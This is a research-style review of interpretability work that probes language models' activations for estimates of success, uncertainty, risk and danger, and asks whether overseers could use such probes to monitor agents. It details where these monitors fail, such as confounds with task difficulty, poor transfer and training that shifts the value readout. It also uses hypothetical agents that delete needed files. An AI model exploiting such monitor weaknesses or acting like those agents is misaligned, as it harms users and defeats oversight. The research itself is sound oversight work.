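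The probes mostly kept predicting high probabilities of success. Llama-3.1-8B answered 25% of the GPQA questions correctly, yet the pre-answer probe's predictions missed the observed success rates by 73 percentage points on average. Its Brier score was 0.719. Its AUROC was 0.550, so it was only slightly better than chance at separating the questions the model answered correctly from those it got wrong.

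Hager and colleagues then tried making the model fail more often during probe training, either by using *dropout*, which randomly disables parts of the network, or by training the model to do worse on easy questions. They fitted the probe to the impaired model's activations and applied it to the original model. Dropout improved the Brier score in 11 of 12 settings, and for Llama on GPQA it cut the pre-answer score from 0.719 to 0.267. But it lowered the AUROC in six settings. The probes became less overconfident without getting much better at predicting which questions the model would fail.

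Even the improved probes did poorly on GPQA. Only one of the 18 probes, which covered three models, two reading positions and three training methods, beat the Brier score of 0.25 that results from always answering 50%.

Probes can also become less accurate when the questions come from a different collection. Jafar, Ghani and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?*, trained probes on Gemma-3-4B's activations just before it answered questions from nine medical collections and five reading-comprehension collections. Moving a probe from one medical collection to another lowered its average AUROC from 0.624 to 0.558, and moving one between reading-comprehension collections lowered it from 0.759 to 0.709. Probes trained on one kind of task did no better than chance on the other.

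Training on several medical collections at once and keeping only 250 of the 2,560 activation entries raised the AUROC on an unseen collection to 0.689. Random sets of 250 entries averaged 0.678, so most of the gain came from using a smaller probe, and the result is only weak evidence that the selected entries hold a general error signal. Only 11% of the selected entries were consistently higher or consistently lower before errors in all the training collections, while the rest were higher in some collections and lower in others.

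Activations can still carry information about correctness on new material. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that linear probes still worked well when researchers trained and tested them separately on each kind of data, but the relationship between activations and correctness changed from one kind to another. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found a similar gap between performance on familiar and new data. It also found that some simpler measures, based on output probabilities and their spread, held up better than raw activations.

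Simple features of a question can predict a model's success better than probes on its activations. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions that followed from a set of premises. For predictions made before the model answered, a baseline using four features, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, transferred better than every probe. An overseer who wanted only a forecast in that setting would not need to probe the model's activations.

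### Value neurons

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for an estimate that follows the chance of success through a whole answer. They used a version of the temporal-difference learning that trains ordinary critics. At each token t, a small two-layer network converts the activations at one layer into an estimate Vₜ. The probe's loss is the sum of the squares of these errors:

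- during the answer, δₜ = γVₜ − Vₜ₋₁
- at the end, δ = r − V_T

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and V_T is the last estimate. The first kind of error measures how far each estimate is from the next, and the second measures how far the last estimate is from the result. Xu and colleagues chose this loss because a probe trained directly on the result could rely on fixed features of the question.

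The loss may also distort the probabilities. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being right, and its first step determines whether it will be. With γ = 1, the correct estimates are 0.5 before that step and either 1 or 0 after it. But if the model will be right, setting the later estimate V₁ to 0.75 minimises (V₁ − 0.5)² + (1 − V₁)². Ordinary temporal-difference learning avoids this by holding the target fixed during each update. A probe that minimised the sum without holding the target fixed could rank situations well and still give the wrong probabilities. Xu and colleagues evaluated the ranking.

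They then pruned the probe by ranking its inputs, each of which is one entry in the model's activations, by the total size of the weights leading out of it, and removing the lowest. In a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, the AUROC hardly fell even when fewer than 1% of the entries remained. The structure of the residual stream doesn't require a success estimate to be concentrated in so few entries. They call the remaining entries *value neurons*, and also found them in other models and on coding and instruction-following tasks.

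To test whether the model needs these neurons, the researchers set the top 1% to zero in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, one layer at a time. The unmodified model solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style maths questions. The table also shows the results for random neurons and for neurons chosen by Wanda, a pruning method based on the sizes of both weights and activations.

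| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda's neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Zeroing the value neurons mostly harmed reasoning. Doing so in layer 2 lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 93.0% to 52.8%, while accuracy rose by 3.6 points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 points on another.

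These neurons clearly matter, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter because they carry an estimate of success. A model that lost only that estimate might give up too early or miss mistakes, but it is hard to see why it would go from solving three quarters of the problems to solving almost none. The neurons probably have other functions as well.

Xu and colleagues describe the interventions as preliminary rather than conclusive causal evidence. They note that probes trained on different sets of answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may include some with unusually large activations. Setting a large activation to zero disturbs a network more than setting a small one to zero, so zeroing random neurons may disturb it too little for a fair comparison.

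Before a model answered, its value neurons were moderately good predictors of whether it would succeed. Across four models and two benchmarks, their average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for a linear probe on all the activations and 0.52 for stated confidence. Question length alone scored 0.62, and in the smallest model it predicted success better than the value neurons on both benchmarks. By the end of the answer, the value neurons' AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

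Xu and colleagues also looked for neurons that track changes in the chance of success. They split each answer into paragraphs, had the model finish the answer many times from the end of each paragraph, and counted how often it was right. If a flawed paragraph lowers the success rate from 80% to 30%, the prediction error is −0.5 (again with γ = 1). They trained a second probe to predict these errors, and again a small share of its input neurons was enough. They call these *dopamine neurons*, after the neurons that signal prediction errors in animals, but they did not look for the mix of optimistic and pessimistic predictions found in animals.

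In one example, a dopamine neuron's activation dropped just as the model made a logical mistake. An overseer could use a signal like that to find the step where a plan went wrong. The second probe also helped models choose what to write next. Three models solved an average of 72.3% of MATH500 when they drafted four versions of each paragraph and kept the one with the highest predicted error, meaning the biggest improvement, compared with 66.1% when they kept one at random. But the researchers trained and evaluated this probe only on paragraphs that changed the success rate by more than 30 percentage points, and many plans go wrong more gradually.

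### The value axis

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a single direction that indicates whether a model is on the right track. They built it from 300 conversations in which a player has to rewrite paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The only feedback is +1 or −1. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's turns, which let the researchers decide when the player would discover the rule.

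They then ran the conversations through Qwen3-8B and recorded its activations on the first paragraph after the discovery. The player meets the criterion partway through this paragraph. If the criterion is a dash, for example, the player meets it when the dash appears. The *value axis* is the average activation on the words after that point minus the average on the words before it, taken over all the conversations.

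To read the axis, Jiang and colleagues measure how closely the model's activations point along it, as a cosine similarity between −1 and 1. On 25 criteria that they had not used to build it, the axis separated words before and after success with an AUROC above 0.95. This is a high score for an easy test, because the later words always come later in the paragraph, and a direction that partly tracked position would also do well. (A follow-up, *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), reports that its own confidence directions are not merely position detectors.)

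The results on other tasks are more informative. Qwen answered 455 questions from AIME, a difficult maths competition, and the researchers asked it 100 times per question whether its answer was correct. The value axis, read just before Qwen replied, separated the questions where Qwen mostly said yes from the rest with an AUROC above 0.75. The readout also dropped sharply when the model *backtracked*, writing something like "Wait" and changing course.

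The AUROC of 0.75 measures agreement with the model's stated assessments of its answers, which could be wrong. The best evidence on correctness comes from 225 programming problems, where the average readout was higher for working solutions than for corrupted ones. However, the differences were largest when the researchers shuffled the lines or replaced variable names with single letters, and real bugs were harder to detect. Single-letter names don't affect whether code works, so the axis seems to respond to how good the code looks as well as to whether it will run.

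Jiang and colleagues also tested the value axis by *steering*, adding a multiple of it to the model's activations at layer 21 while the model worked to see how its behaviour changed. Steering towards high value made the model backtrack less and more likely to say that its answer would be correct. Steering towards low value did the opposite. The effect reversed when they asked whether the answer would be *incorrect*, so steering did not simply make the model say yes. On programming problems, steering towards high value led to shorter solutions with fewer comments.

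So the model's behaviour depends on this direction, which a probe alone could not have shown. This dependence is good evidence that the model has something like confidence, which affects whether it carries on or reconsiders. It is less clear whether this is an estimate of the chance of success.

### When training raises the value of a word

An experiment on arbitrary words produced the finding that most complicates interpreting the value axis as a measure of risk. Jiang and colleagues trained 50 versions of Qwen, each to pick one word, such as "accordion", from a short list. They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. This training does not refer to the value axis.

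The preferred word had the highest readout on the list 21% of the time before training, about the rate expected by chance, and 36.2% of the time after training. In ordinary sentences, the word's readout also rose, by about 25 times as much as the readout for control words. Ten other versions, trained to avoid a word, showed a smaller change in the opposite direction.

In the word-picking game, a model trained to pick "accordion" succeeds when it picks that word, so its internal estimate of success should rise. But the effect spread to tasks where the word was irrelevant. When asked to use their preferred word in function and variable names, the models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they had when steered towards high value. Control words had no such effect.

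Naming a variable "accordion" does not make a program more likely to work, so an overseer who treated the value axis as a probability of success would have wrongly concluded that the risk of failure had fallen. The same mistake could matter more if training had rewarded an agent for freeing disk space quickly, because the readout might rise as the agent deleted files, even ones that people needed. Jiang and colleagues suggest testing whether models trained to misbehave assign higher value to misbehaviour. If they do, the axis would be useful for finding out what an agent is aiming for, which is different from judging how dangerous its action is.

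Other readings support this. After Qwen's post-training, prompts asking it to extract specific information from a text had some of the highest values, and politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China, had some of the lowest. The base model did not show this pattern. A low value might mean that the model predicts it will get the facts wrong, or that it has learned in training that any answer to such a question is likely to displease someone.

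*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* interprets a similar direction more broadly, as an estimate of how well or badly things are going for the model relative to its goals. The researchers trained models in a maze with neutral symbols, then compared activations on rewarded and punished paths. Steering along the punished direction caused backtracking and uncertainty, much as low value did in Qwen, but it also caused refusals and negative descriptions of the model's own state. The direction had these effects even in models that had never trained on the maze.

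The two interpretations overlap, because a model that is likely to fail is also doing badly. They predict different readings when things are going badly but success is still likely, or when things are going well but a rare disaster is possible. Neither paper tests such cases. Action B goes well 99 times out of 100, so a direction that tracked how things were going could give a favorable reading until the loss occurred.

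### Success and failure in agents

An agent can be on track to succeed at one step of a task and off track a few steps later. Kaur, Padhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Actions to Understanding*, searched for directions that separate these two states in a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters. The model carried out simple experiments in ScienceWorld and household chores in AlfWorld, both text-based environments.

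The researchers first labeled steps as successful or failing. From each step in an attempt, they let the agent continue to the end several times and averaged the final rewards. They then compared this average with those from known successful and failing steps using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that limits how often a label is wrong. They set the limit at 10% for each type of error. A step counted as successful if it was consistent with the successful examples and inconsistent with the failing ones, and as failing in the reverse case. Steps that fitted both groups or neither got no label, which probably removed many of the most borderline cases.

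A separate linear probe for each layer and step then learned to predict the labels. In ScienceWorld, the probes were 83–100% accurate on familiar tasks and mostly 73–100% accurate on new ones. In AlfWorld, accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%. The test sets for individual steps may have been very small, since every AlfWorld score is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with 20 examples.

In AlfWorld, the agent either completes its task or doesn't, so the average reward is a probability of success. ScienceWorld gives partial credit for sub-goals, so an average of 0.5 could mean that the agent always finishes half the task, or that it finishes all of it half the time and none of it otherwise. Both cases get the same label, although the second is much riskier.

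Kaur and colleagues also steered the agent towards success at its third step in ScienceWorld. This raised its performance by only 1.1%, which is weak evidence that the agent uses the direction to choose its actions. They describe the result as preliminary.

Other probes have predicted agents' failures early on, though not reliably. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), one model's activations predicted failure in a crafting game with an AUROC of 0.86 after the first round. For another model, in a simulated online shop, the AUROC was 0.59 after the first round but rose to 0.90 by the third.

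Early scores like these can come from recognising difficult tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two programming tasks. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate, without using any information from the attempt itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.5 within either task. In the paper's larger datasets, a predictor of this kind reached 0.945 overall.

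In a comparison of successful and failed attempts by the same agent at the same task, existing monitors had AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55 early in an attempt, which is close to chance. Probes on the activations were also weak at that stage. The signal improved later in the attempt.

An agent may have a risk estimate even if the early score within a task is low, because chance may decide the rest of the attempt. But an overseer cannot use that estimate to choose which attempt to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that stopping attempts early saves computation only when the AUROC within a task reaches roughly 0.84 to 0.93. A much less accurate alarm might be worth having if a failed attempt could delete someone's files, but an overseer would need to know how bad the failure could be to decide how accurate the alarm must be.

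## Language models' internal representations of outcome distributions and uncertainty

Many outcomes vary by degree rather than being simply right or wrong. Someone overseeing a trading agent would want to know how low the account balance could go, which requires more of the outcome distribution than a single probability. One group of researchers has decoded several quantiles of a numerical forecast from a language model's activations, and the result closely resembles the output layer of a quantile agent.

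### Decoding a distribution over the next number

*Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) tests whether a probe can read the spread of a language model's numerical forecasts before the model writes anything. The experiment had Llama-2-7B, an older open model, continue series of numbers written as plain text. The model writes one digit at a time, so measuring the spread of its forecasts normally requires sampling many complete answers.

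They generated about 66,000 series, including waves, bell-shaped curves and random noise. Some stayed between −1 and 1, and others ranged as widely as −10,000 to 10,000. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model once on each series and record its activations at the comma after the last number. The last eight layers together give 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 entries.
2. Sample 100 possible next numbers from the model, to use as labels.
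3. Train a small nonlinear network to predict, from the activations alone, seven quantiles of the sampled numbers: 2.5%, 5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% and 97.5%.

The targets vary widely in size, which makes the probe hard to train. An error of 1% is 0.01 for a target of 1 but 100 for a target of 10,000, so an ordinary probe would learn mostly from the large numbers. Piskorz and colleagues therefore use a probe with two parts, one that picks the order of magnitude and one that predicts the value at that scale. For a target of 347, the first part should pick the hundreds and the second should give 3.47. In a simpler version that predicted only the model's mean, median or top answer, the first part picked the correct order of magnitude more than 90% of the time.

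The probe learns the quantiles by minimising the *pinball loss*, another name for the quantile loss used to train QR-DQN. The probe's targets are the model's sampled answers instead of returns.

The researchers then checked how many of the model's answers fell inside the predicted intervals. The interval from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile should contain 90% of them:

| Probe's training data | Test data | Answers inside the 90% interval |
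|---|---|---|
| Synthetic series | New synthetic series | about 91% |
| Real series from 31 collections | New series from the same collections | 88.5% |
| Real series from four fifths of the collections | Series from the other collections | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series | Real series | 67.7% |

In the last row, 32% of the answers fell outside the intervals, when only 10% should have. Values in the real data ranged from thousandths to tens of trillions, and Piskorz and colleagues suspect this range is the main reason the probe performed poorly on some collections.

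The probe probably distinguishes more uncertain forecasts from less uncertain ones, because its predicted distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles closely matched the distance in the sampled answers across series. Good average coverage alone would not show this, since intervals that are too wide for some series can offset intervals that are too narrow for others.

There is less evidence about the worst outcomes, which matter most for risk. An interval can contain 90% of the answers even when nearly all the others fall on the bad side. The lowest label, the 2.5% quantile, depends on the two or three lowest of 100 samples. The probe does not estimate how far the answers extend below that quantile, so an overseer could not calculate CVaR at 5% from it without further assumptions. A disaster with a 1% probability, like B's, would not appear in the probe's output.

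### The model's answers and the world

The quantile probe predicts the spread of the model's own answers, which may differ from the model's belief about the world. The spread depends partly on the sampling *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its activations. If the researchers had lowered it, the same activations would have led to more similar answers, and the probe would have learned to predict narrower intervals.

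For a model trained only to predict text, the spread is at least a forecast of what comes next in the text, which can differ from what will happen. Investment funds that collapse often stop publishing their returns, so even an excellent forecast of the next published figure could understate the chance of collapse.

On synthetic series, Llama's average forecast was closer to the true next value than the forecast from a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method. But Piskorz and colleagues tested the probe's intervals only against the model's answers, not the true values. They compared the probe's point forecasts with simple calculations from the series, but didn't do the same for its intervals. A model's answers can reasonably vary more when a series is noisy, and anyone can measure that noise without looking at the activations.

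In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) trained probes to predict facts about the world instead. In one experiment, a language model plays a simple game for several rounds against an opponent who picks between two moves with fixed, hidden probabilities. The model sees the payoffs and the history of play. A linear probe, applied just before the model picks its own move, predicts the opponent's probabilities.

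An overseer could turn this readout into an outcome distribution. In one example game, a certain move earns the model 9.6 points if the opponent chooses its first move and 7.9 if it chooses its second. If the probe's estimate is 30% for the first, the model's move has a 30% chance of earning 9.6 and a 70% chance of earning 7.9, for a mean of 8.41. The same calculation would work for a move with a small chance of a very bad outcome.

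The probes did much better than guessing the average opponent. They also did better than the models' stated beliefs in four of the five tasks, which included guessing hidden cards in a form of poker. But a linear predictor given only the moves and payoffs did almost as well at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which are close to a simple count of past moves. Stronger evidence that the models computed something beyond the record of play comes from harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium (the mix of moves from which neither player would gain by departing). The probes estimated these clearly above chance, while the linear predictor was close to chance.

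The decoded beliefs became less reliable as games went on. Suppose the opponent is one of two types, and the first makes a certain move 80% of the time and the second 40%. Each time the model sees that move, the odds in favour of the first type should double, whether in round 2 or round 20. The decoded odds changed by about the right amount early in a game but by too little later, and by round 10 the correlation between the actual changes and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. An agent with this weakness could start a long task with a sensible estimate of a danger and then respond too little to new signs of it.

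The models also made poor use of what the probes could decode. In about 95% of games, choosing the best response to the decoded belief would have earned more than the model's own play. When Sobotka and colleagues steered the models towards a different belief about the opponent, the choices moved towards what that belief implied in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance, though one model did no better than chance in poker. An overseer who decodes a 30% probability from such a model learns something about the game but can't count on the model to act on it.

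### Expected payoffs

A risk-neutral agent would average the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models*, looked for this average in four open models that played 144 two-player games with two actions per player. They defined the *incentive* for an action as its advantage in expected payoff over the other action if the opponent picks at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, betraying the other player yields 4 or 2, an average of 3, and cooperating yields 3 or 1, an average of 2, so the incentive to betray is 1.

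Linear probes could decode from every model which action had the higher expected payoff, even in games not used to train the probes. But in three of the four models, probes could also decode a single payoff copied from the prompt. To find out whether the models used the incentive, the researchers tested whether the strength of the internal signal predicted the model's choice after accounting for the real incentive. It did in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5, which chose the action that game theory recommends about five percentage points more often when the signal was one standard deviation stronger. It did not in the base version, although the two versions made almost identical choices.

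An expected payoff is only a mean, but these games can also be used to test whether a model represents risk. Each player's four payoffs are always 1, 2, 3 and 4, so in a third of the games one of the player's actions pays 1 or 4 and the other pays 2 or 3. Against a random opponent, the two have the same mean but a different spread, like actions A and B. A probe that could identify the more variable action in those 48 games, wherever it appeared in the prompt, would be decoding risk rather than value. The main analysis by Ferraz and colleagues covers the incentives, the strategic structure of each game and the choices, but not this spread.

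### Ambiguity, ignorance and chance

A model's answers can vary because the question is unclear, because the model lacks a fact, or because the outcome depends on chance. An overseer would clarify the request in the first case, supply the missing information in the second, and ask whether the gamble is worth taking in the third.

Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, searched for directions that represent ambiguous input, such as "Where is the bank?", where "bank" could mean a building or a riverside. Using pairs of ambiguous sentences and clearer rewrites, they subtracted the average activation on the rewrites from the average on the ambiguous sentences. They did this separately for four kinds of ambiguity, including words with two meanings and sentences with two possible structures.

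To test the directions, they steered the models along them both ways and asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. Steering changed the answer more for ambiguous sentences than for the clear rewrites, mainly in the lower-middle layers, but the effect was weak. In one example, adding a direction led a model to call a question about the birth year of the "current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous because several people have held the title. The word "current" settles which one the question means, so the direction can make a model report ambiguity where there is hardly any.

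Steering improved the models' calibration only sometimes. A fine-tuning method that discourages changes to the activations outside the ambiguity directions improved it more consistently. This method did better than the same method with random directions, which suggests that the ambiguity directions contain something useful for judging confidence.

Nikas and colleagues treat ambiguity as a form of aleatoric uncertainty and set epistemic uncertainty aside. For risk, though, ambiguity differs from chance. The description of action B is unambiguous, yet B loses 89 one time in a hundred. A direction that represents only ambiguous wording should give the same reading for A and B, so an overseer using it to look for danger would miss the difference in risk.

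Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025), in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, focused on *factual uncertainty*, which concerns whether an answer is true. They used multiple-choice questions to set aside *semantic uncertainty*, which concerns the many ways a text could be understood or continued. They trained two sets of linear models to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's, one for questions the language model answered correctly and the other for questions it got wrong. For a new question, the method compares how well the two sets explain the activations.

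The method predicts whether an answer is correct, as the success probes in the previous section do, so the separation here comes from the choice of questions. The method also barely improved on a simpler probe. For Qwen3-8B, the AUROC was 0.650 for the probability of the chosen answer, 0.829 for a probe on the raw activations and 0.829 for the new method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the three scores were 0.809, 0.811 and 0.812.

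Other probes are meant to detect gaps in a model's knowledge. *KA2L* (2026) reports that a nonlinear probe of this kind reached an AUROC of up to 0.91 on trivia questions, and that deeper layers generally gave better results. A high score shows that the probe can predict unreliable answers, but it is less clear that missing knowledge causes them. The model might never have seen a fact in training, or it might have seen it many times and failed to recall it. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on models' knowledge, including probing studies, for rarely checking what a model saw in training.

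The labels used to train uncertainty probes often mix errors caused by ambiguous requests with errors caused by the model's limited ability. In *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models*, Gros and Devanbu (2025) trained probes to estimate the probability that each line of a generated program needs changing. They counted a line as wrong if a minimal repair that passes hidden tests changed it, and they note that either cause can lead to such a change. The probes reduced the Brier score by about 20% compared with always predicting the average error rate, which makes them useful for deciding which lines to review. But they read the activations of a small model while it processed code written by a much larger model, so they could not have been reading the larger model's own uncertainty.

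A better test for distinguishing ignorance from chance would change the information available to the model. Suppose a model spreads its answers evenly over six cities because it does not know where a company has its head office, and evenly over six numbers when asked to predict the roll of a fair die. The entropy is 2.58 bits in both cases. If the researcher then adds a document that names the city, a signal for ignorance should fall sharply. Adding any document about the die's past rolls should leave a signal for chance unchanged. P(IK) passed the first half of a similar test when it rose after the relevant article was added to the prompt. That result alone does not show that P(IK) distinguishes ignorance from chance, because any good forecast of success would also have risen.

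### Preferences over gambles

Gambles with stated odds avoid most of these problems, because the researcher knows every probability and payoff. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, used such gambles to study Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google. Each gamble could pay $0, $50 or $100, and only the probabilities varied.

The researchers first measured which gambles the model preferred. The model chose between two gambles, the researchers kept the winner and replaced the loser with a random new gamble, and they repeated this for 3,000 choices. This is a form of *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a way of sampling from a distribution by taking many small random steps. If the model picks one gamble over another three times out of four, a sequence that switches between those two will spend three quarters of its time on the first. The gambles that stay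 in the sequence longest are therefore the ones the model prefers.

The researchers then asked the model how appealing each gamble was, recorded its activations, and fitted a linear regression that predicted the preference map from the activations. They used the regression weights as a steering direction. Adding it made the model choose risky options more often in four standard problems, such as choosing between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a guaranteed $3,000, and subtracting it made the model more cautious. A direction built by contrasting words like "danger" and "hazard" with words like "safety" and "protection" had little effect on these choices.

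The regression in this experiment predicts how much the model likes a gamble, so it locates something like a risk attitude rather than a risk estimate, such as the chance of getting nothing. Suppose a cautious model is indifferent between a certain $50 and a gamble with a 20% chance of $0, a 40% chance of $50 and a 40% chance of $100, because the gamble's higher mean of $60 makes up for the risk. A direction for preference should give the same reading for both, although the chance of getting nothing is zero for the certain $50 and 20% for the gamble. The direction may also partly track expected value, since almost any agent that wants money will prefer gambles with a higher mean.

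To find an estimate, a researcher could collect sets of gambles that the model values equally and vary the probabilities within each set. If a probe can still recover the chance of getting nothing, it isn't just reading how much the model values the gamble. The model should learn the odds from experience or get them in several wordings, because otherwise the probe might only be detecting a percentage in the prompt. The researcher should also hold the gambles fixed and make the model more cautious, for example with the preference direction. The model's choices should then change while the probe's readout of the probabilities stays the same.

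Zhu and colleagues' result on this second test is mixed. They asked the model to rate how risky 150 activities were, such as bungee jumping or betting on horses, on a scale from 1 to 7. Steering changed these ratings as well as the model's choices. A person can become more willing to take risks without thinking that bungee jumping has become safer, so the direction may combine the model's attitude to risk with its estimate of risk. Alternatively, the ratings may not isolate the estimate, because "how risky is this?" invites a judgement about likelihood, severity and acceptability all at once.

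Steering affected the ratings most in early layers and the choices most in late layers, which the researchers compare to perception coming before decision in people. I would not put much weight on this comparison, because it is hard to say what the early directions represent. The researchers also measured preferences a second way, by asking how much the model would pay to play each gamble, and the directions from the two methods agree only in later layers. Their correlation was 0.64 at layer 41, 0.04 at layer 10 and −0.63 at layer 1.

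A slot machine is another useful comparison because the true odds stay fixed while the model's behaviour changes. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) let models bet on a machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10% per bet. They trained probes to predict what share of its balance a model was about to bet, after removing the effects of the balance and the number of rounds played. The probes explained 17% of the variation for Gemma-2-9B and 11% for Llama-3.1-8B.

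Every bet had the same 70% chance of losing, so a signal that rises with bet size does not track the true chance of losing. It could still reflect a mistaken estimate of that chance. The researchers found language typical of gambling fallacies in the same conditions that produced risky play, and a model that expects a winning streak may bet more because its estimate has changed, even if its attitude toward risk has not.

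Adding the direction that the probe used to predict bets to the activations did not change the bets. The researchers built another direction by subtracting the average activations in unusually cautious rounds from those in unusually bold ones, and adding this one did change the bets. Removing it lowered the average bet by 3.7% of the balance for Gemma and 5.2% for Llama. An overseer might therefore need one direction to monitor risky betting and another to reduce it. Directions that separated bankruptcy from voluntary stopping were also almost unrelated across three gambling games, so a probe from one game would be a poor monitor for another.

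Risk attitudes measured on gambles may not extend to other decisions. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (2026) compared models' scores on lotteries with their scores on risky dilemmas. The lottery scores failed to predict the dilemma scores under almost all the prompts and levels of reasoning tested. An agent that avoids bad bets could therefore still be careless when cleaning up someone's files.

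### Graded likelihood and danger

Most actions come without stated odds, so an agent has to estimate the odds from general knowledge. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, found directions in language models' activations that separate probable, improbable, impossible and nonsensical events. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, with snow improbable, with fire impossible, and with "yesterday" nonsensical. To find each direction, the researchers subtracted the activations for one kind of sentence from those for a closely matched sentence of another kind, then averaged the differences over many pairs.

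In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions sorted new sentences at least as well as the probability that the model gave to the sentence itself, and often much better. The direction from improbable to probable also correlated well with people's ratings of how likely an event was. For Gemma-2-9B, the researchers combined three of the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible, and compared this with a prediction based on the probability of the sentence:

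| Someone is about to stay awake for… | Prediction from the directions | Prediction from sentence probability | People who said "possible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 94% | 59% | 100% |
| 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The three sentences differ in one word, and the directions order them correctly even though the model assigns them similar probabilities. So the activations contain graded information about what could happen that is largely missing from the model's output probabilities. But the percentages are predictions of what people would say, not of how often the events occur. "Improbable" in this work means uncommon, and many uncommon events, like chilling a drink with snow, are harmless.

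A danger signal would have to respond to both how bad an outcome is and how likely it is. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) provide a candidate in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, in which a character feels that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one direction per emotion, including "afraid" and "calm".

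They then gave the model messages from a user who had taken Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous in large amounts, for back pain, varying only the number of milligrams. They measured the directions just before the model began its reply. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the "afraid" reading rose as the dose became life-threatening, while the "calm" reading fell. Alarming words cannot explain the change, since the rest of the message stayed the same. The model must have used learned information about the drug, or at least about what counts as a large dose.

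This is a graded response to danger, but it isn't a probability. A larger dose makes serious harm both more likely and more severe, so the "afraid" reading could follow either likelihood or severity. It might also represent the emotion that fits the conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues report that these directions track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, and do not by themselves persistently represent any one character's feelings. The danger here also comes from something the user has already done, while an agent's overseer would want to know the consequences of the agent's next action.

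The emotion directions affect what the model chooses. The researchers asked it to pick between pairs of activities and gave each activity a chess-style Elo score based on its choices. Steering with the "blissful" direction while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. So these directions, like those from the gambling experiments, may reflect how much the model favours an option more than how likely the option is to go wrong.

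*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a related signal in Gemma-2-9B. Linear probes could identify whether an option came with pain or pleasure and how intense it was. The paper is similarly cautious, noting that this shows the information is easy to decode and that the probes may depend on the words in the prompts.

A small change to the Tylenol experiment would help separate likelihood from severity. The user could say they took one pill from a batch in which one pill in ten, one in a thousand or one in a million contains a lethal dose. The worst outcome would stay the same and only its probability would change. If the "afraid" reading fell steadily as that probability fell, it would be responding to likelihood. If it stayed high even at one in a million, an overseer could use it to notice that death was possible, but not to judge how probable it was.

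## How to tell an agent's own estimate from the probe's forecast

Researchers train most risk and success probes on real outcomes, and such a probe will use anything in the activations that helps predict those outcomes. It can therefore produce a good risk estimate even when the agent has no estimate of its own.

Suppose an agent cleans up disks and never considers whether anyone needs the files it deletes. Its activations encode whether each file is large, because it needs to know how much space it will free. Half of the files are large. Deleting a large file destroys something that somebody needs 20% of the time, since large files are often datasets with no other copy, compared with 1% for small files. A researcher who trains a probe on the results of past deletions will get readouts of 20% for large files and 1% for small ones. These readouts are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC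 of 0.75, which would be respectable for a published probe. But the probe learned the 20% and 1% rates from the labels, and the agent's activations told it only whether each file was large.

Three different agents could give the same readouts:

- one that encodes the file's size and nothing about risk
- one that estimates the risk of deleting the file but ignores it
- one that estimates the risk and deletes fewer files because of it

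A probe can decode the risk from all three agents, but only the last one uses an estimate of it. An overseer who just wants to block bad deletions could use the probe on any of them, though a forecast based on size will be wrong once the files move to a disk with nightly backups. To explain why an agent deleted something, the overseer needs to know which kind of agent it is.

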